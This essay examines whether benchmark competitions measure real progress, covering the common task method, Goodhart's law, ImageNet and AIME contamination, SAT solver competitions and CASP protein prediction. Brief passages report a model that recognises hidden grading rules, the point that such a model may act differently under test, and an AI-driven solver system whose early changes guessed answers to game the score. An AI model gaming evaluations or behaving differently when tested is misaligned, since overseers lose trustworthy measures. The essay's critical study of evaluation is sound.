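# When benchmark competitions help or distort AI safety research

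## What a benchmark competition is and how to tell whether it worked

In a benchmark competition, many entrants try to solve the same set of problems and the organisers rank them by the same score. Researchers have used these competitions since the 1980s to advance speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition, protein structure prediction and the automatic solving of logical formulas. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, now run them too, hoping for similar progress on problems such as finding hidden flaws in a model. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the competitions did in the older fields. Scores usually rise from year to year, but a method can score higher on the test without getting better at the task the test is meant to measure.

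### The parts of a competition

Suppose a postal company wants software that reads handwritten postcodes. It photographs 12,000 envelopes at one sorting office and pays clerks to type in the correct code for each. Each photograph with its code is an *instance*, one problem in the benchmark. The company publishes 10,000 instances with their answers, so that entrants can develop their programs, and withholds the answers to the other 2,000, which form the *hidden test*. Entrants submit their programs, and the company runs them on the hidden test. The *score* is the percentage of codes a program reads correctly in full, and a public *leaderboard* ranks the entrants by score. The company holds a new *round* each year and pays the winner a *prize*.

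Real competitions vary in every one of these parts. CASP, the long-running contest in protein structure prediction, uses a *blind test*, which is stricter than a hidden test because nobody involved knows the answers when entries are due. Much of machine learning uses public test sets instead. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that statisticians advise locking the test set in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use.

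### The common task method

The modern benchmark competition comes from American research on speech and language, where it began as a defence against the charge that the field was fooling its funders. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of the IBM speech researcher, traces that charge to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce had chaired a committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a letter published in 1969, he accused the speech recognition field of attracting money by glamour and deceit. He also wrote that the work had "been an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

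Jelinek's group at IBM, which started working on speech in 1972, turned the work into experiments by fixing the training material, the test material and an automatic measure of error, then comparing algorithms. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and made whole research groups compete on those terms. Liberman calls this the common task method.

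Hardly anyone liked the method at first. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that prospective users of the technology saw no point in measuring a hopeless project, and researchers complained that constant testing treated them like first graders. The method won them over because it worked, partly in ways Wayne's sponsors had not asked for. Funders could see progress on a chart, and newcomers got a well-defined task with the data supplied. Researchers who had resented two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, and some groups joined without any funding. Liberman credits the method with letting a great many small improvements accumulate over decades, until speech recognition and translation became usable without any major breakthrough.

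### Goodhart's law and the two parts of a gain

The usual warning about scores of this kind is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. The law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*).

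Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it describes a tendency, which allows for exceptions. In a competition, the regularity is the link between a method's score and its usefulness, and the pressure comes from entrants tuning their methods to the score. Sometimes the link holds despite that pressure. Translation researchers adopted an automatic score called BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations, and later had computers search directly for settings that raised it. Church and Hestness recall that one would have expected this search to find bad translations with good scores, but it worked remarkably well.

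So a gain in score needs splitting. One part *transfers*: it carries over from the competition's instances to the use they stand for. The rest is specific to the test. Say that the postal company saves money by using the same 2,000 envelopes in its second round, and afterwards tries both winners on other mail (all the numbers here are invented):

| Envelopes | First winner | Second winner | Gain |
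|---|---|---|---|
| The original hidden test | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| New envelopes, same sorting office | 89% | 93% | 4 points |
| Envelopes from the rest of the country | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

The gain on the leaderboard is 6 points and the gain in the real job is 2, so 4 points are specific to the test. Two of those 4 points disappear on new envelopes because of *overfitting*, which means fitting a method to particular test instances so that it does worse on new ones of the same kind. The other two remain on new envelopes, but only those from the same office, perhaps because its customers write in pre-printed boxes. Such boxes would be a *benchmark artefact*, a feature that a method can exploit to raise its score but that is absent from the real problem. Subtracting one gain from the other works only if the test and the real job are scored on the same scale. Otherwise, one can still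 check whether the new method beats the old one in use, but not how many points of the gain carried over.

Organisers seldom have the whole table. Four checks can fill in parts of it.

### New instances of the same kind

The most direct check is to build a new test the same way as the original and run the same methods on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a decade's worth of programs. Every program did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

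It would be natural to put that down to overfitting, and it would probably be wrong. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three terms:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the overfitting term, the amount by which tuning to the old test inflated the old score. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures are systematically harder than the old ones. Sampling error is chance variation, about one point either way with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. Researchers can't separate the first two terms using a single program's results, but they can by comparing programs from across a decade. Later programs followed more years of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost the most if overfitting caused the drop, but they lost less than the early ones. A test built from only the easiest candidate pictures also reproduced the old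 ImageNet scores almost exactly. Most of the drop therefore came from the new pictures being slightly harder.

Language models give a different result. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and had a language model rewrite each one as a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks and another that computes the answer. They then generated two new versions of each problem. The average accuracy of 16 models, mostly from 2025, fell from 84.46% on the originals to 70.25% on the new versions, and all 16 did worse. To rule out that rewriting itself makes problems harder, the team rewrote two other benchmarks the same way. Scores hardly moved on a widely circulated set of easy sums (up 0.35 points) or on a hard set that few people use (down 1.04). On the 2025 AIME, which had circulated for less time, the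 drop was 7.08 points. Familiarity with the particular problems explains that pattern well. Still, 30 problems is a small sample, and only the developers, who hold the training data, could confirm that the problems were in it.

A model can become familiar with a benchmark because developers tune it towards the benchmark without using the test examples, or because the examples get into its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) distinguishes the two and tests for the second by letting a model keep writing after it answers a question, then counting the other test questions it reproduces word for word with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems. Marking all the reproduced examples wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among four models.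 The corrected figure is rough, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, and the method misses leaked examples that the model doesn't reproduce.

Testing on new instances made with the original recipe can reveal overfitting if the test controls for difficulty, but it can't reveal a benchmark artefact, because the new instances will contain the same artefact.

### Old and new entrants side by side

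Winning scores from different years are a poor record of progress, because the test problems, the computers and the available training data all change between rounds. Rerunning old entrants alongside new ones under the same conditions avoids this problem. The SAT Museum does this for decades of programs that solve logical formulas.

In the picture-recognition study, AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one, while the best later program scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The improvement between the two programs was 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new, so the old test overstated how well each program did but not how much better the later one was. Recht and colleagues found the same across the whole range of programs, whose order hardly changed. Other researchers then built a deliberately different data set, ImageNot, from noisy web data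 and retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The ranking was the same, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes that these benchmarks reliably produce rankings rather than scores.

That conclusion holds less well for language models. In the AIME experiment, one model fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the new problems, and another lost 29 points, twice the average drop. Models now train on huge and largely unknown collections of text, so one may have trained on more material relevant to the test than another. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggest giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

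Reruns also depend on old software still working as it did. Recht and colleagues had to rebuild one method from before the neural-network era, and their version scored 17% below the published result. Even a perfect rerun compares methods only on the instances used. If those come from recent rounds, only recent entrants have had the chance to tune to their style, so it is safer to use instances from several periods.

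### A different real use

The third check is to try a method on the job that the competition was supposed to represent. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and how they did on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's gap. They blame it largely on the assumption that test data and training data come from the same population. People's topics and ways of speaking change, so a system in use has to handle material that did not exist when its makers trained it. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* describes new methods that perform disappointingly even on data sets closely resembling the ones in their own papers.

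This check is the only one that can catch a benchmark artefact, and it bears on *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. It is also expensive, and its results are hard to interpret. Success in one use is weak evidence of success in the next, and a method may fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Netflix, for example, paid a million dollars to the winners of its contest to predict customers' film choices but never put the winning algorithm into service. The reason could as easily have been the cost of running it as the quality of its predictions.

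### What would have happened without the competition

A method can pass all three checks even if the competition deserves no credit for it. Without the competition, the same people might have found the same idea, or a better one, at the same time. The Max Planck essay concedes that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson", and that the people who first used them followed no scientific principles.

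Nobody can rerun history without the competition, so the evidence for its effect is indirect. It includes when an idea first appeared, whether its inventors entered the field because of the contest, and how fast neighbouring problems without a contest progressed. In speech recognition, Jelinek's group was comparing algorithms on fixed tests more than ten years before DARPA's competition, so the competition did not invent the practice. But Church and Hestness maintain that no other sort of programme could have got funding in the America of the mid-1980s. If they are right, there would have been very little speech research without the competition, and most of the credit belongs to the funding it made possible. In machine learning, almost no areas without benchmarks are left for comparison. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks went from a tool for funding decisions to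 the field's dominant way of judging models and coordinating research.

An assessment of a competition should also count the research that nobody did because of it, which is harder to see than the benefits. Church and Hestness complain about a literature with better and better numbers and less and less explanation.

### Why safety is a harder case

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues for safety benchmarks on the grounds that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants the field to work on a new problem must supply a metric for it. It also says that the qualities of a good benchmark multiply, so weakness in one can ruin the whole benchmark. Safety research is at risk of weakness in several of these qualities at once.

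First, the property often has no agreed definition. People agree on what it means to read a postcode correctly, but there is much less agreement on what makes a model honest or free of hidden aims, so organisers score something similar that they can measure. This also makes the third check less reliable, because a trial in real use needs some way of telling success from failure.

The failures that matter most are also hard to measure because they are rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In work by Cheng and colleagues, auditors found no mistakes in 209 generated problems, which showed only that the error rate was probably below 1.4%. Showing in the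 same way that a model fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. On a leaderboard with 1,000 test instances, a model that fails once in 10,000 trials will get a perfect score about nine times out of ten, and so will usually tie with a model that fails one hundredth as often.

Finally, the model may react to the test. A protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts about it, but a language model reads the test as part of its input and may have learned in training what tests look like. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a mild example. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no limits for the voices. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked. When solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared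 with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. This looks like memory, and nothing suggests an intention to deceive. But a model that can recognise a test can also behave differently in one, and fresh instances don't prevent this if they still look like a test.

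## Choosing and renewing the problems: SAT solver competitions

SAT solving has an unusually complete record, because its researchers have kept the programs that won past competitions and can still run them. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether any choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true (SAT is short for satisfiability). The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause offers alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause has to hold. Suppose that someone is planning a meeting under three conditions:

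1. Ann comes or Bob comes.
2. Ann stays away or Carol comes.
3. Bob stays away or Carol stays away.

These clauses are satisfiable, for instance by having Ann and Carol come without Bob. Adding clause 4, "Bob comes or Carol stays away", and clause 5, "Bob stays away or Carol comes", makes them unsatisfiable. To prove this, a modern solver starts with a guess, say that Ann stays away. Clause 1 then forces Bob to come, and clause 3 forces Carol to stay away, which breaks clause 5. Before guessing again, the solver traces the conflict to its cause. Clauses 3 and 5 contradict each other whenever Bob comes, whether or not Ann does, so the solver adds a new clause, "Bob stays away". Without Bob, Ann must come (clause 1), so Carol must come (clause 2), so Bob must come (clause 4), which the new clause forbids.

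This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, transformed the field. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva recall in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* that solvers of the early 1990s could handle a few hundred variables at best, while modern ones routinely handle a few million. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software. But *n* variables allow 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Solvers do well on some kinds of formula and badly on others, so any score depends heavily on which formulas the organisers chose.

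### How a yearly competition runs

Researchers held three SAT competitions in the 1990s, and the present series began in 2002. Each year the organisers call for solvers and for formulas to test them on. Under a rule called "Bring Your Own Benchmarks", the SAT Competition requires each main-track team to submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. At least ten must be moderately difficult, meaning that MiniSat, a classic solver from the 2000s, can't solve them in a minute but the team's own solver can solve them in an hour.

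The organisers then choose the test set. Biere, Fleury and colleagues explain in *The SAT Museum* (2023) that in recent years at least 75% of the instances were new and no more than 14 out of 400 came from one research group. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues break down the 400 instances of 2025 in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*: 184 were new submissions, 116 were older submissions that nobody had used yet, and 100 came from a collection made for an anniversary round in 2022. The new share is exactly 75%, but only if the older unused submissions count as new. Renewing the instances guards against overfitting, since developers tune next year's solvers on the formulas they have just seen.

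Every main-track solver gets 5,000 seconds per formula, and the organisers rank solvers by a penalised average time called PAR-2:

PAR-2 = (time spent on solved formulas + 10,000 seconds × number of unsolved formulas) ÷ number of formulas

The 10,000 seconds are twice the time limit. Because speed also counts, the ranking can differ from the order by number of formulas solved. Among the parallel solvers of 2025, which had a shorter time limit, the one that solved the most satisfiable formulas (172) came third, behind two that solved 171 and 169. Main-track solvers must provide a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, and a wrong answer can disqualify them.

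Entrants also have to publish their source code. In the early years they did not have to, and the 2002 winner, Limmat, followed the ideas of the rival solver zChaff without access to its code.

### Thirty years of winners on one computer

Biere and Heule, who have both entered or organised the competition many times, began collecting and repairing old solvers in 2019. They wanted to answer a claim, which they attribute to Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva among others, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Many download links were dead, and some of the original authors had to search their old computers. The team gathered 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 and ran them all on the same hardware, using the competition instances of 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

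Newer solvers solved more formulas on all six sets, with small exceptions. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify the formula before searching. Biere and colleagues leave a proper analysis of the causes to later work. The operations researcher John Hooker had already complained in the 1990s that a race shows which program is faster but not why.

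The team later added another winner and more instance sets. These are some of the counts of solved formulas that Biere, Fleury and colleagues presented in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024):

| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| zChaff (2004) | 113 | 32 | 57 | 1,890 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
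| Glucose (2012) | 237 | 201 | 156 | 3,199 |
| Kissat (2020) | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 263 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Laurent Simon, who co-founded the series, suggested that the way organisers now select instances might favour newer solvers. His suspicion is reasonable, because if teams have to submit formulas that MiniSat can't solve in a minute, that rule itself will lower the scores of MiniSat and its relatives. Heule reported in *SAT Race 2019* that the organisers also added 200 older formulas that year that MiniSat could not solve in 600 seconds.

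In response to Simon, Biere and colleagues report the same progress on the 2011 instances. The 2004 set also shows progress, but less of it. Between MiniSat in 2008 and Kissat in 2020, the gain is 54 formulas on the 2004 set, a sixth of the total, and 86 on the 2022 set, more than a fifth. Later developers may have tuned their solvers on old sets, which also favours newer solvers. The fairest comparison is probably between two solvers that came after MiniSat and before the test instances. Glucose from 2012 solved 201 formulas in the 2022 set, and Kissat from 2020 solved 276. Neither team can have tuned on the new formulas in that set, although the MiniSat rule may still have put Glucose, a close relative of MiniSat, at a disadvantage.

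One of the paper's reviewers objected that all its authors had a stake in the competition, as entrants or organisers. The authors acknowledge this in the paper, and also that a finding of progress "clearly serves their interest", but reply that their experiments were careful and extensive. They also published the solvers, patches and log files, which is probably a stronger answer because a sceptic can rerun the whole comparison.

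### When entrants supply the test

The table also gives reason for caution about the most recent rounds. SBVA-CaDiCaL, the 2023 winner, solved 53 more formulas than the 2022 winner on the 2023 instances. But it solved nine fewer on the 2022 instances, even though its developers had been free to tune it on them.

This is partly because the mix of formulas had changed. The 2023 winner builds on a solver called CaDiCaL, whose 2019 version solved 256 of the 2023 formulas. That was 24 more than the 2022 winner solved, which is nearly half of the 2023 winner's lead. On the 2022 formulas, the same version had solved 15 fewer than the 2022 winner. Biere and colleagues point out that several teams had been working on techniques for highly regular problems, such as proving that a number of pigeons won't fit into a smaller number of holes, and had arguably submitted formulas on which those techniques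 help. They ask whether the rule about teams bringing their own formulas had caused a large bias. Capping the number of formulas from each group doesn't help much if many groups submit the same kind of problem.

The 2023 winner was still a good solver. On the anniversary set, it came within 24 formulas of the 2022 winner and solved 34 that no other solver in the comparison could. But the 53-formula lead reflects the 2023 instances more than how much solvers improved in a year.

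Other competitions have the same problem. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, summarises an October 2025 meeting of the organisers of 15 automated reasoning contests at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The panel on benchmarks complained that instances often come from a few contributors, or from areas where existing tools already do well, and that a different mix can produce a different ranking. The panellists wanted the field to treat collecting good instances as research in its own right and to reward people for it.

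### Better solvers or better computers

Because the SAT Museum ran everything on one machine, it can't tell how much of the progress that users experienced came from hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider looked at this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They ran three old and three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 200 formulas and 900 seconds for each. The table gives the number solved:

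| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer (106, 98 and 77) did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer (76, 71 and 93), although the best old solver beat the weakest new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

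I would be wrong to split the credit neatly, because the two kinds of progress depend on each other.

In the table, the best old solver on the old computer solved 73 formulas. Changing only the solver raises the best result by 33, changing only the computer raises it by 20, and changing both raises it by 122. Modern solvers make use of memory and speed that a 1999 machine didn't have.

The choice of formulas also limits the result. Fichte and colleagues left out recent competition sets because many formulas in them were too large for the old computer. They chose instead a collection that developers had long used for tuning, and they warn that other formulas or solvers might give different results.

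Neither experiment shows that the competition caused the progress. Grasp introduced clause learning in 1996, and zChaff made it much faster in 2001, before the yearly series started. The series more plausibly helped to spread and refine ideas. In 2005, for example, a solver that combined MiniSat with a simplifier called SatELite won by a wide margin, and many later winners adopted the same approach.

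### Solvers inside other programs

The main track gives a solver one formula at a time, but in most practical applications another program calls the solver repeatedly with slightly different formulas. In this approach, called incremental solving, the solver keeps what it has learned between calls. For instance, if a planner can't meet everyone's wishes, a program can find the largest number that can be met together by running the solver on one relaxed version of the problem after another.

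In 2021 Kochemazov and colleagues tested whether the competition's progress carried over to this kind of use. They could not use Kissat, the 2020 winner, because it had no incremental mode, so they took the runner-up and added switches for five techniques that had distinguished the leading solvers of 2017 to 2020. By turning these on step by step, they could imitate each year's leading solvers with a single program, which they called RLNT.

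They first ran the versions on 1,550 main-track formulas, where each did about as well as the real solver it imitated, or better. Then they put them inside programs for two standard tasks. One task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible (MaxSAT), and the other is to cut a contradictory formula down to a minimal set of clauses that still contradict each other. The right-hand column below is the PAR-2 score over all these incremental tests, with a limit of 3,600 seconds:

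| Solver | Main-track formulas solved (of 1,550) | Incremental PAR-2 in seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat 2.2 (2008) | 603 | 2,303 |
| Glucose 3 (2013) | 666 | 2,062 |
| RLNT-2016 | 849 | 2,056 |
| RLNT-2017 | 870 | 2,152 |
| RLNT-2018 | 890 | 2,153 |
| RLNT-2019 | 889 | 2,134 |
| RLNT-2020 | 978 | 2,754 |

The best version on the main track was the worst in incremental use. In one MaxSAT program, RLNT-2020 solved 695 problems, while Glucose 3, which is seven years older, solved 826. The 2019 version came first on two of the tests, but it beat Glucose by only one formula on one and ten on the other.

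This is the strongest evidence against the competition's record. It has some credibility because Kochemazov co-wrote the 2019 winner, although Marques-Silva had already said, with others, that progress had stalled. Its main weakness is that the team did not adapt the newer techniques to incremental use, apart from resetting their schedules at every call, so better engineering might have recovered some of the gain. Still, users seem to have reached a similar view. Most entrants in the recent MaxSAT competitions built on MiniSat, Glucose or a 2015 descendant of the two, perhaps because many newer winners had no incremental mode.

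Newer solvers have done better in other applications. *The SAT Museum* cites a 2023 study of backbones, the variables that have the same value in every solution of a formula. Finding them also takes many related solver calls, and CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Biere's team, which develops CaDiCaL, counts that study among its own, so this time any bias would favour the newer solver. Dutertre tested solvers from 2019 on formulas that describe arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers, which are common in checking hardware and software. The newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but their ranking differed from the competition's, and the solver that had come second there came seventh. The progress therefore carries over to some real uses, but a user can't assume that the year's winner is the best choice for a particular one.

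### Winners built from earlier winners

Because solver code is open, entrants can easily submit a modified copy of a previous winner. MapleCOMSPS won in 2016, and the next three winners built on it. The 2017 winner added a technique for shortening learned clauses, the 2018 winner added a new way of backtracking, and the 2019 winner added a check for duplicate clauses. Kissat won in 2020, and modified versions of it won the next two rounds. In 2024 a new version of Kissat took all three main-track gold medals, and the runners-up were modified versions of earlier Kissat releases, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024).

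This makes progress cumulative, since each team starts from the best available program and tests one more idea. It also passes on quirks, including artefacts of the benchmark. MapleCOMSPS used one search strategy for the first 2,500 seconds, exactly half the competition's time limit, and another after that. Someone who runs the solver for ten minutes never gets the second strategy. The next two winners inherited the rule, and the 2019 winner replaced it with more frequent switches that don't depend on the clock.

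The pattern has continued. AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track in 2025 by solving 327 of 400 formulas, ahead of Kissat-public with 321 and Kissat-VSA with 317. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, reports that the 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula, and solved 276. The winning totals for the two years aren't comparable because the instances and computers had changed. In 2026 the organisers also gave Biere an award for open-source code that many winners had built on.

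### Solvers that AI systems improve

Language models can now do this kind of incremental improvement themselves. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built by an NVIDIA-led team. The team gave it the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers and ran it on the 400 instances from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. After 70 cycles, the team tested the results on the 2025 instances, which the system had never used. Three evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of these instances, while the official 2025 winner solved 334 on the same computers.

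That is good evidence of transfer to new instances of the same kind. If the researchers picked those three by their 2025 scores, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works, but even the third solved ten more formulas than the human winner.

The experiment also shows how a score influences the work of whoever is trying to improve it. When the system received mainly the number of formulas solved, it concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. Once it also received PAR-2 scores, it shifted to satisfiable ones, where extra speed lowered the average most. Human entrants may respond to the score in the same way. The 2025 winner solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up and four fewer unsatisfiable ones. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles because they feared that the system would find tricks to improve it. In early trials without a fixed set of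 rules, some of the system's changes did make the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. Automatic checks caught these errors.

For 2026, the SAT Competition's organisers created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks* page, these solvers follow the same rules as the others and can win an award, but not the regular prizes. The separation protects human entrants, but the regular ranking may no longer include the best solver available.

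AI tuning also makes it easier to build a solver for one kind of formula, which a general competition doesn't reward. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2026), Sun, Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite parts of a simpler solver separately for each of 11 families of formulas. The resulting solvers beat the standard versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL by more than 30% on average. The solver specialised for assigning a program's variables to a processor's registers solved 18 of 20 formulas, while Kissat solved four. As the team expected, these solvers did not transfer well between families.

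Ordinary tuning sometimes worked even better than the specialised solver. On a family of puzzles called Zamkeller, the researchers cut Kissat's PAR-2 score from 2,230 seconds to 488 by switching off two of its simplification steps, while the specialised solver scored 2,053. Kissat's default settings had worked well on the competition's mixture of formulas, but on this family they made its score more than four times worse.

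## Hiding the answers: protein structure prediction

A SAT competition needs fresh formulas but no secret answers, because a program can check any solution or proof that a solver returns. Nobody can check a predicted protein structure that way. A protein is a chain of amino acids (its *residues*) that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape requires laboratory work with X-rays or electron microscopes, which can take years. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) gets its answers from laboratories that have just finished this work, or soon will, and have not yet published the result.

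### How a round works

CASP has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers set out the main steps in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021):

1. Laboratories offer proteins whose structures they have solved but not released, or expect to solve soon.
2. The organisers publish the amino acid sequence of each protein as a target.
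3. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit a predicted structure. Automatic servers have 72 hours.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures.
5. The organisers publish all predictions and analyses, and the groups discuss them at a conference.

The assessors see group numbers, not names, during their first analysis. CASP (2026) also bars them from entering the category they judge and denies conference talks to groups that have not described their methods.

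The organisers have collected about 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds. According to CASP's latest call for targets, a laboratory that provides a target must hold back papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions are in. In return, it can co-author a paper about the targets. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, lets laboratories mark an unreleased entry as a CASP target.

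Secrecy sometimes fails. For CASP16 in 2024, drug companies supplied data on how small molecules bind to proteins. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, who judged the predictions, learned months after the round that five of the 25 structures of one coronavirus enzyme had been in the PDB well before the deadline (*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, 2025). They also found 18 of the 140 binding strengths in patents and a published paper. They dropped all of these from the analysis, and the results for binding strength hardly changed.

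### The score

CASP's main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), measures how much of a predicted protein is in the right place. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and measures how far the central carbon atom of each residue is from its true position. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on.

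Suppose a prediction for an invented protein of ten residues has errors of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 5, 7 and 15 ångströms. Three residues are within 1 ångström, five within 2, seven within 4 and nine within 8, so the GDT_TS score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) ÷ 4 = 60. If the last residue, at a loose end of the chain, were 40 ångströms off instead of 15, the score would still be 60, but the root-mean-square error, a more common measure, would rise from 5.7 to 13.0 ångströms. A partly correct prediction can therefore earn credit under GDT_TS, which mattered a great deal when most predictions were poor.

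*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scale. A random structure scores about 20, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. The organisers regard anything above 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental structures also contain errors.

A high score does not guarantee that a predicted structure is useful. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who competed that year, points out that a prediction can be accurate across a protein as a whole but wrong at the one site a biologist cares about. Designing a drug requires accuracy of about 1 ångström in the pocket where the drug binds.

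### Slow years and two jumps

In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did not do nearly as well in practice. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP in 1994 to test objectively how well such methods worked. Lupas and colleagues, who were CASP assessors in 2020, explain that some of the earlier successes may have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures that the researchers already knew.

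Thirty-five groups entered the first round, and most of their methods failed. The only meaningful predictions came from copying the known structure of a closely related protein, called a *template*. Methods that tried to calculate the fold from physics did badly. As a result, Wodak, Vajda and colleagues (2023) recall in *Critical assessment of methods for predicting the 3D structure of proteins and protein complexes*, protein scientists found it difficult to publish theoretical papers without taking part in CASP. Of CASP's effects, this is the one it most clearly deserves credit for, because hiding the answers was enough to produce it.

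It is easier to find out that methods don't work than to fix them. Predictions improved until about 2002 because of better ways to search for a protein's distant relatives, then barely improved for a decade.

Evolutionary data restarted progress. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences of many related proteins can reveal which residues are close together. Early attempts failed because of indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also seem to change together. From around 2010, new statistical methods that analysed all pairs at once could separate direct links from indirect ones, and deep learning later improved on these methods. CASP's progress figures show that the share of the best group's predicted contacts that were correct rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. On proteins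 without a template, the average GDT_TS of the best predictions rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018.

The AI company DeepMind, a newcomer, won in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. In DeepMind's own account, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe how a neural network's predictions of the distances between residues guided AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated the advance at about 1.8 times the field's recent progress per round. That was impressive but not revolutionary, and AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

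In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets, and another group did better on only four. On the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best prediction scored below 60.

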